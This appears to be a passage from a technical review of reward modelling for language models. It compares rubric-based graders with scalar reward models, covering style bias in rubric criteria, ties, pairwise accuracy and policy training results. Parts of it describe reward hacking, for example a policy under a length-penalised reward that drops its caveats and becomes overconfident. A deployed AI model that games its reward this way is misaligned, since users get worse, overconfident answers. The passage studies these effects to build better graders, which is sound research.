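Changing the training objective can also reduce shortcuts. Wu and colleagues trained a scalar reward model on rated responses and penalized it for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently. Rewrites lowered its accuracy on ordinary chat by 7.9 points, compared with 15.3 for a standard model. On coding and mathematics, the drop was 15.8 points instead of 20.7, even though the extra training data contained only paraphrases. However, the new model was less accurate than the standard one on the original chat questions (90.5% compared with 93.6%), and on safety questions it was less accurate both before and after the rewrites. When each model picked the best of 64 responses, a language-model judge preferred the new model's choice in up to 59% of cases.

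Bharadwaj and colleagues instead added training pairs in which the response with the exaggerated feature is labeled worse. Average disagreement with human majorities fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with little change in general benchmark accuracy. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* presents a method for separating the causes of quality from features that merely accompany it. Its reward model's scores varied less with response length than those of standard models.

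All these repaired models still return one number. Wu and colleagues also found similar losses of accuracy in three language models that choose between two responses without scoring either. The failures therefore come from what the grader learned, and changing the kind of output would not fix them.

Correcting the reward for one feature can still make the policy worse in other ways. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter policy against the 8-billion-parameter Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2, subtracting either 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens of response. After 600 steps the responses were shorter, as intended, but the policy expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. When they used the reward model alone, without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy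 stayed at the starting policy's level.

Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the penalty redirected optimisation from length to confidence. But the policy may have dropped its caveats simply to save tokens, which could happen even if the reward model had no hidden preference for confidence. Either way, a test on a fixed set of responses would not have revealed the damage. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on such a set can distinguish a successful repair from one that moves the bias to another feature, even if the true quality of every response is known. Detecting the difference requires responses from policies trained on the original and repaired rewards, and measurements of features that the repair did not target. The proof applies to any grader that returns a number, including a rubric.

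## How are criteria drawn from other models' responses without copying their style?

A rubric contains written reasons why one response is better than another, whereas a scalar reward model has to infer them. This is why Zhang and colleagues think they can write rubrics from stronger models' responses that keep only what makes those responses good and leave out their headings, tone and length.

### The argument for insensitivity

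A rubric's reward is a weighted sum of verdicts, so two responses with the same verdicts get the same reward, however different they are in length, layout or tone.

This follows from algebra alone, and a scalar reward model is similar in that its score depends on a response only through the numbers in the network's last layer. But training fills that layer with whatever predicts the labels, while a rubric's author chooses what each verdict is about.

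For style not to affect the reward, the criteria must not reward any style that the user didn't need, and the verifier must give the same verdicts when only the style changes. The criteria must also cover what matters, or the reward won't be useful. For example, a rubric that only checked whether the answer was in English would be useless, even though tone and layout wouldn't affect its score.

Each condition can fail while the other two hold. For example, a verifier may mark a criterion as met when it isn't, even if the criteria are neutral. Writing criteria from another model's responses mainly threatens their neutrality, because they can pick up that model's habits.

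A reward that is insensitive to style neither encourages nor penalizes copying Gemini's headings, so only the divergence penalty discourages the policy's style from drifting.

### Refinement through differentiation

Zhang and colleagues call their method refinement through differentiation. It works as follows:

1. Have a language model, GPT-4.1, write an initial rubric from the prompt alone.
2. Score a pool of responses from other models with the current rubric.
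3. Give the two highest-scoring responses to GPT-4.1, along with the prompt and the rubric.
4. Have GPT-4.1 identify what separates the two responses and return a complete new rubric. It may add, rewrite, split or delete criteria.
5. Return to step 2 with the new rubric.

The simplest version uses one pair of responses from one model. The most elaborate uses four pairs and a pool of 16 responses per prompt from many models. In that version's final round, Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the largest share of the compared responses, only 13.6%.

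Two features of this design make copying less likely. GPT-4.1 isn't told which response is supposed to be better, so it has to judge which differences matter. It also has no difference to write down when both responses share a habit, such as when Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote both and both open with a diagnosis in bold type. Pairs from two different models lose this second protection. The instructions to GPT-4.1 ask for criteria that are specific, self-contained and easy to verify, but they contain no warning against criteria about style.

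Zhang and colleagues show one refinement in full. The prompt describes a young girl with repeated pain at the inner corner of the eye, long-term decongestant use, chills, double vision when looking sideways, and a congested optic disc. The expected diagnosis is cavernous sinus thrombosis, a dangerous blood clot in a venous channel behind the eyes. Both responses come from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Criterion (shortened) | Initial weight | Refined weight | Response 1 | Response 2 |
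|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct diagnosis | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| States that it is an emergency | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Links the eye pain and decongestants to an earlier infection | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Explains the double vision by damage to the sixth cranial nerve | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Explains the congested optic disc | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Explains the chills | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Includes a disclaimer or advice to seek care | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
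| Mentions high-dose intravenous antibiotics | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Mentions orbital cellulitis as an alternative | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Requires urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis | – | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Notes that other cranial nerves may be affected | – | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Avoids an incorrect main diagnosis | – | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Both responses score 18/20 at first. After the refinement, Response 1 scores 25/27 and Response 2 scores 22/27. (The paper omits the weight of the imaging criterion, but the totals only work if it is 2.) The new imaging criterion is the kind the method is meant to find, because it concerns something a doctor must do and a response can meet it in any style.

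Other criteria in the rubric are less convincing. One rewards a disclaimer, which neither response contains, so GPT-4.1 must have introduced that criterion itself. A stock disclaimer would earn as many points as meeting the criterion for urgent imaging. "Avoids an incorrect main diagnosis" mostly repeats the criterion for giving the correct diagnosis, although the instructions forbid overlap.

The verdicts are also doubtful. As printed, Response 1 mentions no cranial nerve except the sixth and never discusses the eye pain or the decongestants, yet it gets credit for both related criteria. Without those four points, it would score 21/27 and finish behind Response 2, and the initial tie wouldn't have occurred. The paper may have shortened the responses for print, so the verifier may have received more text. If it didn't, false credit decided the order in this example.

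### Contrast with weak responses and with labelled pairs

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* also draws criteria from responses, but mostly from responses of modest quality. Four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters answer each instruction. A 72-billion-parameter model then reads the answers, writes a checklist of ways a response could fail, and gives each item a weight from 0 to 100. The simpler alternative, direct prompting, generates a checklist from the instruction alone.

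Viswanathan and colleagues compared the two methods by hand on 50 instructions and had GPT-4o repeat the comparison on 500. "Naturalness" means that the items follow from the instruction, and "atomicity" means that each item tests one thing.

| Method and evaluator | Naturalness (%) | Objectiveness (%) | Comprehensiveness (%) | Atomicity (%) | Preferred overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, by hand | 94.9 | 88.5 | 74.0 | 68.0 | 38.0 |
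| Candidate-based, by hand | 93.9 | 91.9 | 82.0 | 90.0 | 56.0 |
| Direct, GPT-4o | 88.0 | 88.9 | 69.2 | 98.6 | 40.6 |
| Candidate-based, GPT-4o | 85.1 | 89.7 | 64.8 | 99.0 | 51.2 |

Candidate-based checklists score higher overall in both evaluations, but their advantages differ by quality. Their 22-point advantage in atomicity shrinks to 0.4 points when GPT-4o grades them, and their advantage in comprehensiveness reverses. Neither evaluation tested whether the items were about style, and some are. For a question about how dyspraxia affects incident command in the fire service, the checklist assigns a weight of 90 to a logical flow of information, 80 to covering several effects of dyspraxia, and 75 to concision.

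*CDRRM* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) starts from pairs of responses with a known winner. A judge model selects the dimensions that matter for the instruction, such as logical consistency or safety. It then analyses each response on those dimensions, supporting every point with a passage from the instruction and one from the response. A second model turns the two analyses into a short rubric that explains the preference. *CDRRM* keeps the rubric only if a judge using it to compare the responses again picks the labelled winner. A smaller model learns to write such rubrics from about 3,000 of the examples that pass.

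Most of the improvement seems to come from the separate analysis. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, average accuracy on three benchmarks was 76.4% without a rubric, 79.0% with rubrics learned from examples that skipped the analysis, and 85.8% with the full method. On RM-Bench, which varies the style of the responses, the full method gained 11.4 points over using no rubric, but only 0.3 points when the analysis was skipped.

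But the final check doesn't distinguish good reasons from spurious ones. If the winner of a pair happens to have more headings, a criterion that rewards headings predicts the label as well as one about content does. The required quotations prove only that the responses differ. *CDRRM*'s showcase includes a criterion based on style. A user asks for an executive summary of a company, and the worse response is long, heavily formatted and cut off in mid-sentence. One generated rule requires a complete summary, which is enough to identify the better response. Another forbids headers and bullet points that the user didn't request. The second rule is as much about style as one favoring bullet points would be, and a complete summary in bullet points would break it.

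*CDRRM* also writes its rubric after seeing the two responses it has to judge. That suits choosing between them, but Zhang and colleagues need a rubric that stays fixed while the policy produces thousands of new responses.

The risk of copying style is greatest when a method assumes that one response is better than the other. *QUBRIC* (2026) pairs a response from a stronger teacher model with one from the policy and treats the teacher's as better. It tells the rubric writer to turn anything the better response does well and the worse one lacks into a critical criterion, and to treat content common to both as probably essential. If the teacher usually ends with a summary table and the policy never does, the table could easily become a critical criterion. *QUBRIC* says that rubrics should summarise an ideal response's "core contents", but the rubric writer has to decide what is core.

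### How much style gets into the criteria

Zhang and colleagues report that their rubrics contain "diverse and concrete criteria instead of superficial stylistic features". Their evidence comes from two analyses of medical rubrics.

For one of them, GPT-4.1 listed the changes between initial and refined rubrics, and a clustering algorithm grouped them by type. Only 2.1% of the changes required a specific structure or format, and 0.5% concerned tone or the quality of communication. Another 11.7% shifted a criterion from superficial qualities to substantive ones. On these figures, refinement removes more style than it adds. However, GPT-4.1 was describing its own revisions, and the percentages don't show how many style criteria the rubrics contained before or after.

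The largest type, at 16.7%, requires explicit statements, justifications or declarations. These criteria are hard to classify. In the medical example, "States it is a medical emergency" became "Explicitly states CST is a medical emergency". The explicit statement may be vital for a patient. But a response that recommends immediate intravenous antibiotics and an urgent scan already conveys most of the message, and it scores lower than one that adds the sentence. A rubric with many such criteria rewards longer answers even if none of its criteria are about length.

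The other analysis sorted the criteria from rubrics refined with diverse responses into 20 types of ability. Five of the types involve presentation, with example criteria that reward clear separation between the parts of an answer, cautious phrasing, a disclaimer, concision, and a direct and unambiguous recommendation. Some of these are not superficial, since overstating a diagnosis is a fault in medicine and a criterion for concision discourages padding. But they still reward how a response is written, which contradicts the claim of insensitivity.

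A few style criteria can outweigh the substance. *Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan et al., 2026) gives the example of a question whose correct answer is Canberra. The rubric has one criterion for correctness and two for style, all with equal weight, so a wrong answer in the right style scores 2/3, while a plain "Canberra" scores 1/3. If correctness had a weight of 3 and each style criterion a weight of 1, the correct answer would win by 3/5 to 2/5, but it would lose again if each style criterion had a weight of 2.

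*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring this problem. It rated 574 human-written and 732 model-written criteria for how necessary and how rigid they were. Of the model-written criteria, 17.9% received the lowest rating for necessity, compared with 10.1% of the human-written ones. Rigid but unnecessary criteria made up 13.7% of the model-written set and 8.4% of the human-written set. In one case, a user asked for Java code to translate every possible database query from one language to another. The model's rubric required a particular software library and design pattern that the user hadn't mentioned, and it had no criterion for acknowledging that the task was impossible.

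These ratings cover needless criteria of every kind, so they give only a rough idea of how common style criteria are. The models in *RubricBench* also derive their rubrics from the instruction alone, so the needless criteria cannot come from copying another model's responses. GER-Eval, a study cited by Chen and colleagues, found that one model's rubrics are consistent with each other but differ considerably from those of other models. Some of the style in a rubric, like the disclaimer in the medical example, may therefore come from the model that wrote it.

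None of these studies directly tests whether rubrics written from a model's responses are insensitive to that model's style. Researchers could test this by writing one set of rubrics from Gemini's responses and another from a different model's, then using both sets to score pairs of responses that have the same content but imitate the two models' styles. If the rubrics are insensitive to style, neither set should favour the style of the model it came from.

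### Ties and the pressure to break them

Good responses tie more often when a rubric checks fewer things. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, and two responses each meet any given criterion with the same probability, independently of the rest. The two responses tie about 18% of the time if that probability is 50%, 31% if it is 90%, and 46% if it is 95%. Zhang and colleagues tell GPT-4.1 to aim for criteria of which a model fails about half, which is where ties are rarest in this calculation. But as a policy learns from the rubric, it will meet more of the criteria, so ties will become more common.

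Adding criteria helps only if the new ones separate responses that the old ones did not. *CDRRM* reports that most rubrics in an existing training set had at least seven criteria, and that deleting up to three from each rubric changed a reward model's accuracy by no more than 0.42 points. Many of the criteria were evidently redundant.

Useful new criteria have to come from ever finer differences between responses, which conflicts with the aim of not copying style. Two excellent medical answers will usually share the diagnosis, reasoning and treatment, so the remaining differences are more likely to be in optional detail or presentation. Yet Zhang and colleagues begin their instructions by telling GPT-4.1 that the current rubric fails to separate high-quality responses, and they don't give it the option of replying that the two are equally good. The procedure therefore treats a tie as a defect,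 even though it may be the correct result.

*RubricBench*, by contrast, has human annotators write criteria without seeing any responses. They therefore cannot copy a response's style, but they also can't know which distinctions the criteria will need to make. In one case about hydration, both responses met every criterion, so the judge model, which had to choose between them, invented a consideration that was not in the rubric.

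### Testing whether a criterion is needed

Language models are poor at finding bad criteria just by reading a rubric. Yang and colleagues added a plausible but harmful criterion to standard rubrics and asked two models which version was better. On rubrics from HealthBench, a medical benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right in 40% of cases when it read only the rubrics, and in 91% when it compared responses written to satisfy each version.

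Yang and colleagues test whether a proposed criterion is necessary. A model writes the best answer it can that violates the criterion, then makes the smallest edit that satisfies it. If a judge doesn't prefer the edited answer, the criterion is unnecessary. For example, a proposed criterion for a multiple-choice question about which number is prime could require the answer to check the options in at least two separate steps. If an answer already justifies the choice well in one step, splitting the justification in two doesn't improve it, so the method rejects the criterion.

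Deleting the required feature from a good answer alone would give the wrong result here, because it would remove the whole justification and make the criterion look important. Yang and colleagues accept a criterion only if it passes both comparisons. Average accuracy on nine sets of paired responses was 79.2%, and 76.1% without the test on independently written answers. On the chat questions of RM-Bench, accuracy was 68.0% with that test, 63.9% without it and 63.0% for rubrics written directly from the prompt.

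The same experiments include a version of refinement through differentiation in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash writes the rubrics and all criteria have equal weight. Compared with direct prompting, it raised accuracy from 62.1% to 84.2% on a set of reasoning problems, but by only 0.04 points on the RM-Bench chat questions. Comparing strong responses seems to help most when they differ in substance that a model can check.

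The necessity test still depends on a language model's preference between two responses. If that model prefers answers with headings, a criterion that rewards headings will pass the test.

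## Do criteria pick the better response more often than scalar reward models?

Researchers usually test a grader on fixed pairs of responses before anyone trains a policy against it. A reference label records which response in each pair is better, and the grader's pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which it picks that response. The label may come from people, a stronger language model or a known correct answer. Most of the responses come from models other than the one the grader will train, so these tests measure how well a grader judges unfamiliar responses. They don't include responses that a policy has learned to write to raise its score from the grader.

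Guessing gives 50% accuracy only if the grader always picks one of the two responses. Scalar reward models almost never give two responses exactly the same score, while rubrics often do. Suppose a rubric orders 45% of pairs correctly and 25% wrongly, and ties on the other 30%. Its accuracy is 45% if ties count as errors, 60% if they count as half correct, and 64% if researchers exclude them.

Some tests avoid ties by showing a judge model the rubric and both responses and asking it to pick the better one. This is easier than the usual task in training, where the verifier scores each response without seeing the other.

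### Pairs of strong and weak responses

Zhang and colleagues tested their rubrics on 1,000 of their training prompts. They sampled the "high-reward" pairs from Qwen3-8B and the "low-reward" pairs from Qwen3-8B-Base, the weaker model they later trained. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and also supplied the reference labels. Each result uses the majority vote of five gradings and counts ties as errors. "Good" pairs come from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and "great" pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro, except in the last row, where they come from many strong models.

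| Responses used to refine the rubric | High-reward pairs (%) | Low-reward pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 40.3 | 66.2 |
| One good pair | 42.2 | 67.9 |
| One great pair | 45.8 | 66.7 |
| Four great pairs | 49.2 | 68.9 |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 47.9 | 69.8 |

Refinement helps most on the high-reward pairs, where accuracy rises by up to 8.9 points, compared with 3.6 on the low-reward pairs. Zhang and colleagues hoped for this pattern because, in their theory, the harmful errors are those made among the best responses.

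Because ties count as errors, the rubrics could be better than guessing despite their 49.2% accuracy on high-reward pairs, but how much better depends on how many pairs tied. If 25% tied, the rubrics ordered 66% of the remaining pairs correctly. If only 5% tied, they ordered 52% correctly, which is barely better than chance.

Ties also make the improvement hard to interpret. Because ties count as errors, new criteria that break them at random still raise accuracy, since half of the broken ties fall the right way. Randomly breaking ties in 18% of the pairs would produce the whole rise from 40.3% to 49.2%. One great pair does better than one good pair even though both versions add criteria, which is some evidence against this explanation. A count of the ties in each column would show whether random tie-breaking explains the rise.

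The table also can't show whether rubrics are more accurate than scalar reward models, because Zhang and colleagues did not test a scalar model on these pairs.

### Direct comparisons with scalar models

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* compares checklists with scalar reward models on RewardBench, a widely used collection of labelled response pairs, and the checklists mostly do worse. For this test, Viswanathan and colleagues wrote the checklists from the instruction alone. A 72-billion-parameter judge then scored each response on each item from 0 to 100, which makes ties rare.

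| Grader | Chat Hard (%) | Safety (%) | Reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B (scalar) | 89.9 | 93.0 | 98.1 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B (scalar) | 76.8 | 90.5 | 97.3 |
| Checklists | 80.7 | 71.4 | 88.5 |

On the easier Chat pairs, ArmoRM scored 96.9% and the checklists scored 90.0%. The checklists beat ArmoRM only on Chat Hard, even though the model that judged with them was nine times the size of ArmoRM.

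The checklists did worst on safety, and Viswanathan and colleagues warn that they are no substitute for safety training. This is probably because a checklist drawn from a harmful request measures whether the response did what the user wanted. A refusal then fails most items, although the benchmark often counts it as the better response.

Rubrics do better on newer benchmarks. Liu and colleagues compared *CDRRM* with several scalar models on RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness.

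| Grader | RewardBench (%) | RM-Bench, hard (%) | RM-Bench, overall (%) | RMB (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B (scalar) | 90.4 | 49.8 | 67.7 | 72.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (scalar) | 92.5 | 46.6 | 70.1 | 77.0 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B (scalar) | 95.1 | 44.8 | 70.9 | 78.3 |
| BR-RM-Qwen-8B (judge that reasons in words) | 91.0 | 76.1 | 85.0 | 79.6 |
| CDRRM-8B, judge not fine-tuned | 90.4 | 81.1 | 86.1 | 80.8 |
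| CDRRM-8B, fine-tuned judge | 92.0 | 81.0 | 85.8 | 83.2 |

The scalar models are slightly ahead on RewardBench, but *CDRRM* leads them by more than 30 points in RM-Bench's hard condition, where style favors the worse response. However, *CDRRM*'s rubric writer has the advantage of seeing both responses first. BR-RM, which Liu and colleagues do not class as rubric-based, comes within about a point of *CDRRM* on RM-Bench overall. Much of the advantage over scalar models may therefore come from having a judge compare two responses and explain its choice, with or without a rubric.

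The choice of scalar models matters just as much. The table leaves out Skywork-Reward-V2, whose 8-billion-parameter Llama version scored 86.5% in the hard condition and averaged 92.8% over all three conditions. The 14-billion-parameter version of *CDRRM* scored 83.4% in the hard condition and averaged 87.6%.

The result reverses when both graders start from Qwen3-8B. The scalar version scored 70.1% in the hard condition and averaged 82.6%. CDRRM-8B, whose two parts were each fine-tuned on a few thousand examples, scored 81.0% in the hard condition and averaged 85.8%. But these comparisons combine figures from two papers, which report different hard-condition scores (54.0% and 44.8%) for the same 70-billion-parameter INF-ORM model, so an 11-point lead across papers is weak evidence.

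Graders that write their rubrics from the prompt alone do much worse. In Liu and colleagues' table, Rubric-RM, an 8-billion-parameter rubric writer and judge from the OpenRubrics project, scored 62.2% on RM-Bench, lower than all three scalar models above.

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Rubric-ARM, which was meant to improve on Rubric-RM. Training alternates between a rubric writer and a judge, both based on Qwen3-8B. The writer sees only the prompt. Both models earn a reward when the judge, using the rubric, picks the response labelled as better in the data. Xu and colleagues report an average gain of 4.7% on reward-modelling benchmarks, but the baselines of the same size are judges that reason in words, so the gain doesn't show how Rubric-ARM compares with scalar models.

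*Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested both systems independently. On RewardBench, Rubric-RM scored 76.9% and Rubric-ARM 79.4%, more than ten points below the 8-billion-parameter scalar models in Liu and colleagues' table. On RewardBench 2, where a grader mostly has to pick the best of four responses, they scored 54.4% and 60.8%, while the scalar models that Malik and colleagues built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored between 69.4% and 72.9%. This second comparison is rough because Yue and colleagues average only five of the benchmark's six domains.

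### When criteria make a judge less accurate

A rubric can also make a judge less accurate. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, measured this with two judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, each of which wrote its own rubrics. They first used 350 response pairs from JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult questions in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. GPT-4o wrote both responses in every pair. Their second test set, PPE, has about 10,200 human preferences between responses from 20 models.

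| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench (%) | GPT-4o, PPE (%) | Llama, JudgeBench (%) | Llama, PPE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| Written with eight sample responses | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| Refinement through differentiation | 67.6 | 66.4 | 56.9 | 66.3 |
| Shen and colleagues' best method | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

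Rubrics written from the prompt alone lowered accuracy by 10 to 16 points in all four tests. On JudgeBench, GPT-4o lost 12.7 points, far more than sampling error could explain with 350 pairs. Ties may account for part of the loss. Shen and colleagues add up the weights of the criteria each response meets and count a response as preferred only if its total is strictly higher. If tied pairs count as errors, a vague rubric that most responses satisfy can easily bring accuracy below 50%.

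Showing the rubric writer sample responses from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro raised GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench by 11 points over using no rubric. The samples did not help in the other three tests. They may have helped on JudgeBench because its questions have correct answers, which the samples can reveal to the rubric writer. Human preferences in PPE are harder to infer from a few samples.

These results are also an outside test of Zhang and colleagues' method, refinement through differentiation. It did much better than writing rubrics from the prompt, but it improved on using no rubric only for GPT-4o on JudgeBench. In the other three tests, it lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 0.7 points.

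Shen and colleagues' own method improved accuracy in every test. It splits any criterion that more than two of the eight sample responses meet into narrower ones, and rejects criteria that overlap or that favour a weak model's response over GPT-4o's. The average rubric grows from 7.4 criteria to about 20. Finally, the method gives less weight to criteria that tend to agree with each other, so that ten versions of one criterion don't count as ten separate reasons. This weighting raised GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench from 70.0% with equal weights to 73.3%.

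Yue and colleagues found losses even when the judge was given the rubric and all the responses, and so did not have to add up verdicts. Every rubric in their comparison came from the prompt alone.

| Judge | Rubric writer | RewardBench 2 (%) | RewardBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 57.0 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 50.6 | 78.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57.0 | 82.7 |
| Rubric-ARM judge | None | 62.0 | 85.5 |
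| Rubric-ARM judge | Rubric-ARM writer | 60.8 | 79.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | None | 68.3 | 89.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.7 | 88.0 |

Xu and colleagues trained Rubric-ARM's rubric writer to produce rubrics that would help this judge, yet the judge is six points more accurate on RewardBench without them. It also does better than the original Qwen3-8B, so the training evidently improved the judge more than it improved the criteria.

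The effect of explicit criteria varies widely by type of question. With rubrics from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3-8B's average on RewardBench 2 hardly changed, but its accuracy rose from 30.0% to 41.1% on precise instruction following and fell from 69.6% to 53.4% on safety. Explicit criteria suit instructions such as a word limit, which a judge can check one by one. The safety result matches the weakness of the checklists on RewardBench.

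Yue and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash classify 200 of Qwen3-8B's failed judgements from each domain. Missing criteria accounted for 34.2% of the failures and misaligned or rigid criteria for 24.1%. Telling the judge that the rubric was only an AI-generated reference did not solve the problem. They attribute these failures mainly to writing the rubric without seeing the responses, and do not extend this criticism to the human-written rubrics that come with some benchmarks.

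A judge can instead use a written guide for each domain, with a procedure for judging and a list of principles. A language model develops the guide from 100 labelled cases, and the judge then uses the same guide for every new prompt. This raised Qwen3-8B's score on RewardBench 2 from 57.0% to 70.5%, and its safety score from 69.6% to 93.3%. Explicit guidance can therefore be very useful when labelled examples show which guidance works.

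But the guides, though readable, can overfit to the domain they were developed on and mislead a judge in other domains. A guide developed on questions about staying on topic lowered accuracy on factual questions by 21.3 points, while one developed on general chat raised it by 13.8.

### What fixed pairs miss

A fixed test set can also miss the responses on which graders differ most. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, search for those responses directly. They took 1,000 prompts from a pool of rewritten benchmark questions and collected five responses to each from a pool of 20 language models. Ten scalar reward models scored every response. After rescaling each model's scores to run from 0 to 1, Luo and colleagues looked for the response pairs with the largest disagreement between two reward models, A and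 B:

|[s_A(y₁) − s_A(y₂)] − [s_B(y₁) − s_B(y₂)]|

Here s_A and s_B are the rescaled scores, and y₁ and y₂ are two responses to the same prompt. For example, if A scores the responses 0.9 and 0.3 while B scores them 0.4 and 0.6, the disagreement is |0.6 − (−0.2)| = 0.8. The test cases are the ten response pairs with the largest disagreement for each of the 45 combinations of models, 450 in total. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better response in each pair.

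The ranking differed substantially from the one on RewardBench 2. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B came first, agreeing with Claude in 91.6% of its cases. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the scalar model that did very well on RM-Bench, came last with 24.9%.

That figure doesn't mean the model is wrong three quarters of the time on ordinary responses. When two reward models prefer different responses, one of them must disagree with Claude, and the ten agreement rates average almost exactly 50%. The rescaling may also put some models at a disadvantage. If a few extreme scores squeeze the rest of a model's scores into a narrow range, the selected pairs will mostly be ones where the other model has a strong preference.

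The choice of judge seems to matter less. On 200 of the selected pairs, Claude, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM-4-Plus agreed with one another 94.5% to 96.0% of the time, and each agreed with the majority of three human researchers at least 92.5% of the time. The ranking also stayed stable when Luo and colleagues repeated the procedure five times with new samples of prompts and models.

The competition didn't include any rubrics, so it doesn't show whether they would hold up better. Researchers could enter a rubric against a scalar model and collect the responses on which the two disagree most. This would test the claim about unfamiliar responses more directly than another average score on a fixed benchmark.

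### Accuracy as a guide to training

A grader's pairwise accuracy only weakly predicts how good a policy it will train. Viswanathan and colleagues found that the reward models Skywork and ArmoRM were much more accurate than checklists on RewardBench but generally less useful for training. They note that this agrees with earlier work by Malik, Razin and their colleagues.

In Zhang and colleagues' theory, a more accurate grader can train a worse policy because accuracy counts every pair equally, while training gives exponentially more weight to responses with high scores. On random pairs from the starting policy, a grader that reverses the order of only the top tenth of responses is wrong only when both responses belong to that tenth, so its accuracy is 99%. A grader that orders the top tenth correctly but reverses the order of everything below it has an accuracy of 19%, yet it trains the better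 policy under strong optimisation.

A rare error can do even more damage. A grader that scores the worst 2% of responses above the rest, but otherwise ranks responses correctly, is right on 96% of random pairs. Yet strong optimisation against it leaves the policy worse than before training.

Testing on strong responses, as Zhang and colleagues did, should better predict the results of training, but their sample of 1,000 pairs was too small to detect small differences in accuracy. Rubrics refined with four great pairs were 1.3 points more accurate on high-reward pairs than those refined with diverse pairs, but the standard error of each accuracy is about 1.6 points. The rubrics refined with diverse pairs trained slightly better policies.

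## Do criteria train better policies than scalar rewards?

Accuracy on fixed pairs is a poor guide to training, so it is better to compare graders by training the same policy with each kind and measuring the results. Few researchers have done this with a learned scalar reward model. The most direct experiment is in an appendix to *Chasing the Tail*, where Zhang and colleagues trained the same policy on the same medical prompts with each of three scalar models and five kinds of rubric.

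### Eight graders for the same medical prompts

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base as the policy on 5,000 prompts. To build the scalar models, they sampled two responses to each prompt, either both from the policy's starting model or both from Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4.1 picked the better response in each pair. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on these choices for ten passes, and trained a third scalar model on both sets of pairs. GPT-4.1 also wrote and refined the rubrics, and GPT-4.1-mini was the verifier. All eight runs used the same reinforcement learning settings.

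The win rate is the share of 1,000 new prompts on which GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's response to one from Qwen3-8B, a post-trained version of the same base model. The other measure is the policy's score on HealthBench. Before training, the policy had a win rate of 10.8% and a HealthBench score of 0.1721.

| Grader | Responses used to build it | Win rate (%) | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | Policy's own, one pair per prompt | 26.8 | 0.3036 |
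| Scalar | Gemini 2.5 Pro, one pair per prompt | 22.4 | 0.2798 |
| Scalar | Both sets of pairs | 30.7 | 0.3032 |
| Rubric | None (prompt only) | 21.7 | 0.3004 |
| Rubric | One good pair | 22.4 | 0.2912 |
| Rubric | One great pair | 26.5 | 0.3163 |
| Rubric | Four great pairs | 31.4 | 0.3348 |
| Rubric | Four great and diverse pairs | 34.4 | 0.3513 |

Training with rubrics written from the prompt alone gave a win rate five points lower than training with the scalar model fitted to the policy's own responses, and about the same HealthBench score. Explicit criteria therefore gave no advantage until GPT-4.1 had strong responses to compare.

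The best rubrics beat the best scalar model by 3.7 points on win rate and by 0.048 on HealthBench. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error of a difference between two win rates is about 2 points, so the 3.7-point lead is suggestive but not conclusive. The 0.7-point lead of the rubrics refined with four great pairs could easily be due to chance. The table also has only one figure per grader, so it doesn't show how much results vary across repeated training runs.

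The fairest comparison in the table is between the scalar model trained on Gemini's responses and the rubrics refined with one great pair, because both used two Gemini 2.5 Pro responses per prompt. The rubrics did better on both measures, by 4.1 points and 0.037. However, fine-tuning the policy to imitate two Gemini responses per prompt gave a win rate of 25.8%, almost as high as the rubrics' 26.5%.

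Training the scalar model on Gemini's responses instead of the policy's own lowered its results on both measures. Zhang and colleagues suspect that it learned superficial features. Its training data also contained no poor responses, although it had to grade many early in the policy's training, and that alone could explain the drop.

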